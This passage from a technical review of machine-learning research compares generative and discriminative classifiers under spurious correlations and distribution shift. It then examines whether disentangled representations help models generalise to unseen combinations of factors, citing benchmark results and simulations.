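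This account may not fit pretrained networks. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reversed the task, so that networks pretrained on ImageNet had to name the background and the bird was the shortcut. The networks did badly when bird and background conflicted. They still recognised the background well in pictures without a bird, so they had learned the right feature but gave it too little weight.

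### Results on five benchmarks

The task in CelebA is to predict whether a person in a photograph is blond, and the dataset contains very few blond men. Camelyon has tissue images from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW has satellite images, with later years in the test set and large differences between regions. The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of some demographic groups correlate with the label.

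For every benchmark except Camelyon, the measure under shift is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. On Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background.

Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all the classifiers from scratch and used no knowledge of the shift. They chose settings by accuracy on in-distribution validation data, averaged over the classes. They used the default image-generation settings for the diffusion models. For the discriminative image networks, they tried three sizes and searched over learning rates and weight decay for each. The table compares the generative classifiers with standard training and with the best result from any discriminative method, including three designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

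| Benchmark | In-distribution: standard | In-distribution: generative | Under shift: standard | Under shift: best discriminative | Under shift: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

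The gains on Waterbirds and Camelyon are large. On CelebA, the generative classifier beats the best discriminative method by only half a point. That method simply draws equal numbers of training examples from each class, which raises worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9%. The scoring rules above may have a similar effect, since they leave out p(y) and so treat rare and common labels as equally likely, though the paper's general algorithm includes p(y). On CivilComments, the generative classifier beats standard training by 8.1 points in worst-group accuracy but is 10.8 points worse overall.

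### Effective robustness

A classifier can do better on shifted data just because it is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ achieve. If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy get 70% on the shifted set, a model with 80% and 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points.

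Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. On some shifted test sets, standard accuracy predicted a model's accuracy almost perfectly. Training on more diverse data was the only method that gave effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy than this trend predicts, on several natural shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) likewise found that CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge set of captioned images, was above the trend on all the ImageNet shifts tested.

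Li, Kumar and Pathak's generative classifiers showed effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon, where the results were noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they were more accurate than the discriminative models both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, but followed the same trend. The largest gain in the table is therefore what one would expect from a discriminative model with the same in-distribution accuracy. The generative classifiers also showed effective robustness on Living-17 and, much more strongly, on Entity-30, two benchmarks that test known classes on unfamiliar subclasses.

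Results on ImageNet had been similarly mixed in 2023. A diffusion classifier trained only on ImageNet got 30.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with 20.8% for a discriminative network that was slightly more accurate on ordinary images. But ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a classifier may do well there just because its mistakes differ from a ResNet's, as Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues note. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, the diffusion classifier got 33.9%, compared with 36.4% for a ResNet-50 that was less accurate on ImageNet.

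### Tests of other explanations

Li, Kumar and Pathak checked whether something other than the generative objective could explain their results.

**Training signal.** On CivilComments, the paper compares the average gradient for typical comments with that for exceptions to the shortcut. In the discriminative model, the gradient for typical comments quickly vanished. In the generative model, the gradients for the two groups stayed similar and rose slightly. This fits the paper's account, but a language model can always make a comment a little more probable, so its gradient would not vanish even if it had stopped learning about toxicity.

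**Modelling the text without the label.** Moving the label token to the end makes the same network learn p(x) and then p(y|x). Its worst-group accuracy was then 35.4%, compared with 35.7% when it learned only p(y|x) and 61.4% with the label in front. To reach the higher accuracy, the network therefore had to predict the words from the label, because learning to predict every word without it was not enough.

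**Model size.** The diffusion model has 395 million parameters, while a ResNet-50 has 26 million. But larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on CivilComments the discriminative model was the larger one. Size is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the diffusion model's architecture may still help with images.

**The image encoder.** The diffusion models work on images compressed by a VAE that other researchers had pretrained on additional data, so the generative image classifiers were not trained entirely from scratch. Replacing the VAE with a simple linear compression fitted to each benchmark improved results on two of three benchmarks, but on Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still far above the 32.2% of standard training, but it reduces the gain over standard training by more than a third.

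### Pretrained baselines

Training from scratch makes the comparison fairer, but few people would build a bird classifier that way. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds validation data and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Also training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. Both figures are higher than the generative classifier's 79.4%, although the retraining uses knowledge of the shortcut to balance the data.

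Pretraining on more data can remove a shortcut without such knowledge. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) left CelebA out of its results because CLIP was no less accurate on blond men. But CLIP still relies on other shortcuts. Its accuracy on baby pacifiers dropped by 69.1% in pictures without a baby.

Li, Kumar and Pathak also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA. The fine-tuned model did better than one trained from scratch but did not match the effective robustness of the generative classifier. Their results are most relevant to fields where no suitable pretrained model exists.

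### When a discriminative classifier wins

To find out when each approach does better, Li, Kumar and Pathak simulated data with a label y of −1 or +1 and three kinds of features:

- A core feature with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- A shortcut feature equal to yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest, where B sets its size.
- About a thousand noise features unrelated to the label.

The discriminative method was logistic regression, and the generative method was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class with a shared covariance matrix Σ. LDA classifies by the sign of w · x, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) and μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means.

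With σ = 0.15, both methods had similar in-distribution accuracy, but LDA did much better on examples where the shortcut was wrong. It gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both measures.

σ matters because, given unlimited data, the formula for w gives the core feature a weight of 2/σ². The shortcut has class means of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B², or 4.4/B, and it always adds 4.4 to the classifier's score or subtracts 4.4 from it.

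| σ | Average contribution of the core feature | Contribution of the shortcut | LDA's accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | 4.4 | Almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 63% |

With σ = 0.6, ignoring the shortcut would give 95% accuracy on these examples. LDA thus relies on whichever features vary least within a class relative to the difference between classes. This protects against shortcuts only if the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut.

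The result also depends on how much the noise features vary. When they vary a lot, logistic regression uses them to fit individual training examples, and LDA tends to do better both in-distribution and under shift. When they vary little, logistic regression does better on both. In between, if the shortcut is strong, logistic regression can do better in-distribution and LDA under shift, as in the CelebA and CivilComments results. Li, Kumar and Pathak matched the real benchmarks to these cases according to which classifier had done better, so the match does not test the theory.

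### Contrary results

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Chroma-VAE* that a generative model alone does not prevent shortcut learning. They trained a VAE to confine the shortcut to a small part of the latent code, then trained a second classifier on the rest.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, object that LDA has an exact solution that suits Gaussian data, while logistic regression finds its weights step by step. They used gradient descent to train two small neural networks of nearly equal size on similar simulated data. The discriminative network learned to use the core feature. The generative one did worse overall and in the worst group at every amount of training data, and its performance fell to nearly random as they added noise features. A pair of small transformers showed the same pattern.

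The generative network predicts a single bell curve for each feature, but the shortcut has two peaks for each label, one for typical examples and one for exceptions. The network therefore could not fit the shortcut exactly, however much data it had. The experiment shows that a generative objective does not always protect against shortcuts, but a more flexible density model might have done better.

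Kasa, Raavi and colleagues also rewrote film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English, so that style predicted sentiment in 90% of the training examples. A generative GPT-2's worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero, while that of BERT, a discriminative model, was about 27%. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the training objective may not be the only cause of the gap.

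Their results on CivilComments contradict those of Li, Kumar and Pathak. The table gives overall accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy for models trained from scratch. The 2026 figures are for the largest model size.

| Source | Discriminative encoder | Language model, label after text | Language model, label before text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Kumar and Pathak | 90.6%, 53.3% | 91.7%, 35.4% | 79.8%, 61.4% |
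| Kasa, Raavi and colleagues | 91.9%, 42.2% | 92.1%, 54.0% | 90.0%, 36.7% |

Part of the conflict may come from how readily each classifier labels a comment toxic. The smallest generative model in the 2026 study had 88.6% accuracy overall and 0% in the worst group, the same scores as a classifier that labels every comment harmless. The generative classifier of Li, Kumar and Pathak had only 79.8% overall, so it must have labelled many harmless comments toxic. Labelling comments toxic so readily lowers overall accuracy but catches toxic comments that the classifier would otherwise miss. A fairer test would adjust the decision thresholds until both classifiers had the same overall accuracy. Different thresholds can't explain why putting the label last worked so much better in the 2026 study.

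For large pretrained models, the evidence is also mixed. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2024) found that a classifier built from the image generator Imagen had a 99% shape bias, meaning that it almost always classified objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that uses the same text encoder. Changing the background texture reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 72.4%, and OpenCLIP's from 97.5% to 90.1%. The diffusion classifier was also more easily misled by large objects, but less likely to attribute one object's colour or shape to another.

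Fathi and colleagues blame the scoring rule, which adds up errors over the whole image. Suppose a landbird covers 10% of a picture of a lake. The label "landbird" reduces the error by 0.05 per pixel on the bird, and "waterbird" reduces it by 0.01 per pixel on the lake. Averaged over the image, the reductions are 0.005 and 0.009, so the classifier picks "waterbird" because of the lake.

An exact model of p(x|y) would not be biased towards large regions. If 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, seeing a lake multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19, however many pixels the lake covers, because once part of it is visible, the rest gives no further evidence about the label. A clear view of the bird could easily outweigh that. The bias therefore comes from the approximate model and its score, and it may be smaller in a model trained on the benchmark itself.

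### Cost

Li, Kumar and Pathak ran the diffusion model 200 times for each image in Waterbirds, CelebA and Camelyon, with 100 noise samples for each of two labels, whereas a ResNet needs one run. With Stable Diffusion and ImageNet's 1,000 labels, classifying one image took about 1,000 seconds, even though the method dropped unlikely labels early. *Just Leaf It* (2024) saves time by arranging the labels in a hierarchy and discarding whole branches, but *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) still lists the computation required as a drawback.

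Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that using a weak discriminative classifier to shortlist classes for the diffusion model saves time and improves accuracy. Kilbertus and colleagues had suggested combining discriminative and generative models in this way.

Generative text classifiers need less compute because they take one run per label, or only one run in total if the label comes at the end. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative or Discriminative?* that generative text classifiers had an advantage when the network was large and labelled data were scarce, while a discriminative encoder was the best choice for very small networks.

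### Does the causal direction explain the gains?

The anti-causal account predicts that modelling p(x|y) helps when labels cause inputs. Labels cause inputs in Waterbirds, whose makers chose a bird and then composed the picture. In CivilComments, people read each comment and then judged it, so the text causes the label by the editing test of Castro and colleagues. The discriminative classifier follows the causal direction there, yet Li, Kumar and Pathak found that the generative classifier did better in the worst group. This result would fit the account if the label stood for the writer's hostility, which came before the text. But in Li and colleagues' simulation, the label always causes both the core and shortcut features, and which classifier does better still depends on how noisy the features are.

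A bigger problem for the account is that p(x|y) itself changes in these benchmarks. Its case for generative classifiers depends on p(x|y) staying the same while the label frequencies change. A new hospital produces different images of the same disease, and testing on waterbirds shown against land backgrounds changes how often each background appears with each bird. Correcting for label frequencies does not help with either change.

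A fuller causal model of Waterbirds would treat the background b as a second cause of the image:

p(x|y) = Σ_b p(b|y) · p(x|y, b)

The way a bird and a background produce a picture, p(x|y, b), stays the same, and only p(b|y) changes. Someone who knew that backgrounds were now unrelated to birds could replace the old 95% and 5% with equal shares, and the lake would no longer count as evidence about the bird. The classifiers of Li, Kumar and Pathak do not separate p(x|y, b) from p(b|y), so the invariance of p(x|y, b) cannot explain their gains.

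A richer training signal explains the results better, but only if it comes from predicting the input from the label, since learning p(x) as well as p(y|x) did not help on CivilComments. This explanation is uncertain for text, because Kasa, Raavi and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the same benchmark. For images, the gains on Waterbirds and Camelyon are too large to dismiss, but they are evidence that the training objective is useful rather than that the causal direction itself matters.

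## Controlled tests on unseen combinations and values of factors

Real-world benchmarks can't settle whether disentangling improves generalisation, because their true factors are unknown. With dSprites and Shapes3D, whose factors are known, researchers can withhold chosen combinations or values of those factors during training, then test on the withheld cases. They can also check whether a failure starts in the encoder or the decoder. These tests require a disentangled representation, which unlabelled images alone do not determine.

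### Why unlabelled images do not determine the factors

Suppose a program draws a shape with horizontal position z₁ and size z₂. The two are independent, and each has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now rotate this code by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The new coordinates also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, which is zero. Since they are jointly Gaussian, this makes them independent. The code u therefore has the same distribution as z, but each of its coordinates mixes position and size. Increasing z₁ by 1 changes both u₁ and u₂ by 0.71.

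A decoder that rotates u back before drawing produces the same images, with the same probabilities, as a decoder that uses z, so even infinitely many unlabelled images could not show which code the program used.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations keep the distribution the same but make every new coordinate depend on every factor. This holds even for distributions that a rotation would change. For example, if the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate by 45 degrees, and convert back, which turns the code (0.50, 0.84) into (0.24, 0.76).

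Disentangling is still possible in practice under the theorem, but success depends on assumptions about the model and the data. The β-VAE makes one such assumption if Burgess and colleagues are right that adding independent noise to each coordinate favours some codes over others. But if position and size need equal precision, this noise does not favour z over u.

### Disentanglement scores and downstream tasks

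Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. They used six VAE-based methods, each with six regularisation strengths, and 50 random seeds for each setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

Identifying the good models required knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not identify them reliably. Copying the best settings from another experiment did not help much either. These settings did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when the data set and the metric stayed the same, and in 54.9% when both changed.

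To test whether disentangled codes are more useful, the researchers trained simple classifiers to recover the factors from each code. On the versions of dSprites, five of the six disentanglement metrics correlated with the classifiers' accuracy. The correlation was weaker on Shapes3D and did not hold on the other data sets. It may arise because some metrics partly measure how much information a code contains.

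They also measured learning from few examples by dividing the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably raise this ratio. The ratio is an imperfect measure, since a code with accuracies of 40% and 50% gets 0.8, while a better code with 70% and 100% gets 0.7. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the study, again found no reliable gain and added that the metrics do not always measure the same notion of disentanglement.

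Few of the models behind the negative result were reliably disentangled, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that better disentangled representations might have helped more. The training data also covered all combinations of factors, so the study did not test unseen ones.

### Reconstructing unseen combinations

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, withheld dSprites and Shapes3D images from training in three ways, then tested whether the models could reconstruct them.

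| What training lacked | dSprites | Shapes3D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | Ellipses in the bottom-right corner, within one range of sizes and rotations | Cylinders of one size and orientation, with floor, wall and object colours all from the upper half of the colour range | All models succeeded |
| Every image with a certain pair of values | Squares in the right half | Oblong objects with colours from the upper half of the range | All models failed |
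| A range of values of one factor | All shapes in the right half | Floor colours from the upper half of the range | All models failed |

The tests withhold very different shares of the possible combinations. In dSprites, the first withholds about 0.4%, the second withholds a sixth and the third withholds half. The third tests extrapolation, so a model can't pass it by recombining values it has seen.

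The models were an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs with β = 8 and β = 12, and three versions of FactorVAE, which directly penalises statistical dependence between the coordinates of the code. The researchers measured disentanglement with the D part of the DCI score, using a linear probe. The scores varied widely, but models with higher scores did no better on any of the tests.

The models failed in different ways, however. When shown a square on the right, models with tangled codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models drew the most similar shape they had seen there. A blurred blob can have a lower pixel error than a sharp but wrong shape, so average error alone is a poor guide to whether a model has combined the factors correctly.

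One objection is that copying an image does little to make a network learn how factors combine. Montero and colleagues therefore designed a composition task with two input images and an instruction, such as "take the shape from the second image and everything else from the first". The table shows the results on dSprites. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct image, so lower is better.

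| What training lacked | D | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Every image with a certain pair of values | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| A range of values of one factor | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The task produced highly disentangled codes without any extra penalty, but the models still confused shapes when they had to draw unseen pairs.

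### Predicting the factors of unseen images

While these experiments tested whole autoencoders, Schott and colleagues tested how well networks predict the factors from an image. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 methods. Some models learned disentangled codes from single images or pairs of related images, some learned to predict the factors directly, and some started from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

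Besides dSprites and Shapes3D, the researchers used two data sets with more realistic images. CelebGlow contains generated faces that vary in properties such as smiling and age. MPI3D contains photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger and has seven factors. Each training set had about 30% of the images. The researchers did not withhold images by shape, because shapes have no natural order.

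They measured performance for each factor with

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the factor)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Scores generally fell on unseen combinations, on values between those seen in training (interpolation) and on values beyond them (extrapolation). The drop was largest on MPI3D. On Shapes3D, the models did fairly well on everything except extrapolation, and on CelebGlow, scores fell only slightly for combinations and interpolation.

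When a factor's value lay outside the training range, models tended to predict a value closer to the training average. For example, if the training sizes average 2 and an object has size 5, a model might predict 3. Different architectures made similar errors. The encoder in the earlier example, which multiplied a measurement by 80 instead of 100, also pulled its estimates towards the average. That was the best response to noise in that example, but dSprites images have no noise that would justify it.

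Most of the error was in predicting the unfamiliar factor. If only an object's size was outside the training range, a model could still predict the object's position almost as accurately as usual. The networks had therefore learned to treat the factors somewhat separately, even though they could not extrapolate along any of them.

Schott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between D and R² on the test images, which seems to conflict with the 2021 results. However, they calculated D on codes for both training and test images. A code that fails on the test images would have lower values of both D and R², which may partly explain the correlation. The disentangling methods also did worse overall than networks trained to predict the factors directly.

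The researchers also gave the final prediction network the true factors as input, in some cases with their signs reversed, and its R² was at least 0.99 on every test. This is unsurprising, because the network only had to copy numbers or change their signs, but it shows that the final network was not the bottleneck. It could have predicted the factors accurately from a code that stayed disentangled on new images, but the encoders did not produce one.

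### Identifying new pairs of features

The usual scores may also overrate the codes. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, describe two ways this can happen. First, a metric may match two factors to the same coordinate. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for blue squares and 1 for yellow circles, and takes either value at random for yellow squares and blue circles. It predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each, so a metric that picks the most informative coordinate for each factor may pick this one for both.

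Second, a representation can encode information in a combination of coordinates. Suppose an object is blue when two binary coordinates are equal and yellow when they differ. Neither coordinate alone carries any information about colour, so a metric that scores each coordinate separately would not detect that the pair encodes it.

Mahon and colleagues therefore match each factor to a different coordinate and calculate two new scores. One measures how accurately that coordinate alone predicts the factor. The other measures how much accuracy a neural network loses when it predicts the factor from every coordinate except that one. A large loss means that the other coordinates do not duplicate the information.

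The next experiment tested whether classifiers could use the codes to identify new pairs of familiar features. For example, the training set might contain blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares, and the test set yellow circles. The task is classification, so a poor decoder cannot affect the result. If the code keeps colour and shape separate, the classifier can recognise "yellow" and "circle" individually, both of which it saw in training.

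Existing methods generally did badly on this task. Their accuracy correlated with most disentanglement scores, most strongly with the two new ones. Mahon and colleagues conclude that existing models are less disentangled than earlier scores implied.

Whether that is right depends partly on which images the definition of disentanglement covers. If a code only has to separate the factors on combinations like those in training, it can be disentangled and still fail on new ones. A definition that requires separation on every combination already includes successful generalisation, so saying that disentangled codes generalise becomes uninformative. In practice, a user can only measure separation on combinations like those in training.

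### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

A wrong reconstruction could mean that the encoder produced the wrong code or that the decoder produced the wrong image from the right code. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, examined the codes to determine which had happened. They used the composition task again because it produces highly disentangled codes, and added MPI3D to the data sets. They trained VAEs and also Wasserstein autoencoders, which constrain the distribution of codes over all images rather than the code for each image.

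On dSprites, a Wasserstein autoencoder trained on images with no squares in the right half had a D of 0.98. Its reconstruction error was 2.0 on training images and 45.1 on images with squares there. The models usually reproduced the position correctly but changed the shape, for instance to an ellipse. On Shapes3D and MPI3D, they also got the colour or position right and the shape wrong.

The encoders already made mistakes by shifting the codes for unseen combinations towards those of familiar ones. As a result, a square on the right could get almost the same code as another shape there. On MPI3D the shifts were smaller, but the codes for unseen combinations were more variable.

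Since the encoder and decoder had trained together, this did not prove that the encoder would fail by itself. Montero and colleagues tested it in two other ways:

- They trained encoders to output the true factors, without any decoder. The predictions for unseen combinations again shifted towards familiar ones.
- They trained an autoencoder on all the images, froze its decoder and trained a new encoder without the withheld combinations. The decoder could draw every combination, so any errors had to come from the new encoder. It still failed.

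This fits the claim of Kilbertus and colleagues that there is no reason to expect an encoder to work outside its training data, even if its code has the right dimensions. It also directly supports their distinction between discovering the dimensions and placing each example along them, because the encoders had learned separate coordinates for shape and position but still placed the unseen squares wrongly.

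Two more elaborate models did not reliably handle unseen combinations either. CascadeVAE has separate discrete coordinates, which might suit a factor such as shape, but it could not reconstruct a familiar shape in a new position. Commutative LieGroupVAE learns a flexible structure for how the factors transform an image. It succeeded on unseen pairs of floor and wall colours but failed on unseen pairs of object shape and colour.

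### Generators that receive the true factors

The decoder can also fail, even when it is given the correct codes. In 2021, Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and trained a decoder on the true factors. On the withheld images, this decoder had a lower loss than the full autoencoders, but it still drew the wrong shape or colour. Deeper convolutional decoders did no better.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, studied the same problem in a simpler setting. A network receives the coordinates x and y and has to draw a blurred white spot at that position. During training, the researchers withheld all spots in a large square in the middle of the image, or in one corner, but the network still saw every value of x and every value of y.

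They supplied the coordinates in several forms, always with separate inputs for x and y, but none of these forms worked. When asked for a spot deep inside the withheld region, the networks drew several spots, each sharing one coordinate with the requested position. For example, a request for (14, 14) might produce spots near (14, 5) and (5, 14). The networks had memorised the training images and were adding together those that matched either coordinate.

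Liang and colleagues describe this behaviour with a measure of similarity between two positions:

K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ

Here κₓ is 1 if the two x values match and 0 otherwise, and κᵧ is defined the same way for y. K is 1 if either coordinate matches, whereas drawing the spot correctly requires both to match. The actual similarities between the networks' outputs closely followed K.

The inputs were perfectly separate, so the mixing must have happened inside the network. To locate it, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's activity changes when x or y changes slightly. They calculated

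1 − |gₓᵧ| / (|gₓₓ| + |gᵧᵧ|)

where gₓₓ and gᵧᵧ are the squared sizes of the two changes, and gₓᵧ measures how far they point in the same direction. The score is 1 when the changes are perpendicular and 0.5 when they are identical. It declined through the layers, so the later layers were mixing what the input had kept apart. The task does not require this. In a correct picture of a spot away from the edges, the pixel changes for x and y are perpendicular, and the score would be 1.

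A disentanglement score for the latent code cannot detect this problem because it ignores the layers that come after. Liang and colleagues addressed it by making the network turn each separate factor into an image-sized representation. They did this either with a modified architecture and regularisation or with specially chosen training images, and the networks then combined x and y correctly from little data. A Gaussian spot is a vertical stripe at x multiplied by a horizontal stripe at y, so a network that has learned to draw the stripes and multiply them can put a spot anywhere.

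More powerful generators have the same difficulty. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained diffusion models on rendered scenes with separate inputs for each concept. They tested three kinds of pairs, each with 100 possible combinations:

- the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube
- the colour of a sphere and its direction from a brown sphere
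- the colour and number of the spheres in a scene

They withheld 0, 10, 30, 50 or 80 of the 100 combinations but kept every individual value in the training set. With 80 withheld, each sphere colour appeared with only two cube colours. The number of training images stayed about the same, so any decline could not be due to having fewer images. A separate classifier checked whether the generated scenes were correct.

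Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers withheld more of them from training. Using 100,000 training images instead of 10,000 helped but did not prevent the decline. Combining two colours was the easiest task and combining colour with direction was the hardest, although the models remained accurate on seen combinations in both. The models were less reliable at counting, even on seen combinations, so the counting results are harder to interpret.

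With half the combinations withheld, the models tended to replace a colour with a similar one, such as purple with red or blue, and to draw one object too many or too few, but their errors in direction had no clear pattern. In a more realistic test with ten types of object, the models often drew only one object when asked for an unseen pair.

### What this means for the causal direction

A generator that turns factors into images works in the causal direction. In these experiments, it receives the exact causes, and the same program renders the images in training and testing. These conditions are close to ideal for the argument of Kilbertus and colleagues, which assumes that a model fitted to a causal mechanism approximately identifies it. The generators nevertheless learned rules that work only near their training data, so working in the causal direction is not enough to make a network generalise.

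The results don't contradict the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which concerns the rendering program, not the network trained to imitate it. They show that a constant mechanism can be hard to learn from limited combinations, as in the earlier example where two functions fitted the doubling mechanism equally well between 0 and 1. The success of forced rendering supports this reading, because Liang and colleagues kept the direction of prediction the same and changed how the network could represent the factors or which images it was trained on.

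The failures also affect the proposal to infer an image's causes by searching for a code from which the decoder can reproduce it. If the decoder cannot draw a square on the right, no search will find a code for one. Comparing the reconstruction with the image could at least reveal the problem. In the dSprites example, the error on unseen squares was 22 times the training error, so a system with a simple error threshold could reject the image instead of classifying it as an ellipse, although it would still not recognise the square.

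### When unseen combinations are easy

Some unseen combinations cause little trouble. Montero and colleagues propose that the difficulty depends on whether the factors affect the same part of the image. The following example uses four-pixel images, where 1 is white and 0 is black. In the first case, the left two pixels show a wall and the right two show a floor. In the second, the shape is either a one-pixel dot or a two-pixel bar.

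| Step | Wall and floor colour | Shape and position |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | 0000 (both black) | 1000 (dot on the left) |
| Change only the first factor | 1100 (white wall) | 1100 (bar on the left) |
| Change only the second factor | 0011 (white floor) | 0010 (dot on the right) |
| Add both changes to the starting image | 1111 | 0110 |
| Correct image with both changes | 1111 | 0011 |

A model can learn the wall and floor changes separately and add them, as an additive decoder does. But adding the shape and position changes puts the bar in the middle, so the model has to learn that the bar's second pixel moves with the first.

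To test this explanation, Montero and colleagues withheld combinations of both kinds. The table gives the results for one version of the Wasserstein autoencoder.

| Data set | Withheld images | Same part of the image? | Training error | Test error | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Squares in the right half | Yes | 2.0 | 45.1 | 0.98 |
| Shapes3D | Pill-shaped objects in half of the colours | Yes | 7.5 | 224.2 | 0.97 |
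| MPI3D | Cylinders in half of the positions along one axis | Yes | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| Shapes3D | Warm-coloured floors with cold-coloured walls | No | 5.9 | 32.9 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders and spheres with a salmon background | No | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.97 |

Disentanglement is about equally high in every row, so it does not explain the differences. The error for floors and walls still rose more than fivefold, but in another version of the same model it rose only from 5.1 to 6.4. The encoders also placed the codes for these unseen combinations roughly where they should be.

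In Shapes3D, the easier test also withheld fewer images, which could partly explain its lower error. But in MPI3D, the easier test withheld more images (about a sixth, compared with an eighth), so the amount of missing data cannot be the whole explanation.

This distinction also helps to explain why Schott and colleagues got relatively good results on Shapes3D. They point out that the floor, wall and object are mostly in fixed places, so a network can identify a colour from one spot in the image. In MPI3D, the network first has to locate the robotic finger. Schott and colleagues never withheld images based on shape, so the networks' failures on MPI3D also show that the problem is not limited to shape.

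Other successes occur because the training set includes many images close to the missing ones. When the only missing ellipses are those in one corner at certain sizes and rotations, the network has trained on almost identical ellipses at slightly different positions and angles. It can interpolate between them whether or not its representation is disentangled, which is why every model passed the easiest test in 2021.

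How well a model generalises also depends on where the gap is. Montero and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with images of a single circle, using a decoder that receives the coordinates of every pixel along with the code. The loss rose from 116 to 158 when they withheld circles from a patch in the middle, but from 114 to 4,313 when they withheld them from a corner. The middle patch has training examples on all sides, while the corner has them on only two. When they added a second shape and withheld only one of the two from the middle, the models failed there too.

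Liang and colleagues' networks failed even when the gap was in the middle, but those networks had a different decoder and the gap was large. Together, the two experiments suggest that a network's architecture can determine whether it can interpolate.

Both explanations apply to earlier reports of success. Montero and colleagues discuss a model by Higgins and colleagues that could draw a room with an unseen combination of a white suitcase, blue walls and a magenta floor. It is unclear how many similar combinations the model had seen, and the three colours affect separate parts of the image. Jeong and colleagues note that earlier successes with diffusion models involved single objects with continuous properties such as colour values, so training covered the possible combinations densely.

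### Object-centric models

Object-centric models divide the latent code into slots, ideally with one object per slot. A decoder can then draw each object separately and combine the pictures. This should help with unseen combinations of objects, because each object mostly affects its own part of the image. Slots alone do not separate the properties of a single object, such as its shape and rotation, which affect the same pixels.

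*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) examines how well object-centric models handle new combinations. It also revisits the hypothesis that VAEs with disentangled codes would handle them, which it calls reasonable, but notes that the early results supporting it were not robust and did not extend to harder tests.

Researchers are also trying to build the combination of factors into the network. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) uses representations that bind a role, such as shape, to a filler, such as triangle, and adds operations on these pairs. It focuses on factors that interact, which it describes as the hard case where existing approaches still struggle.

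## Transfer to new tasks and training on correlated factors

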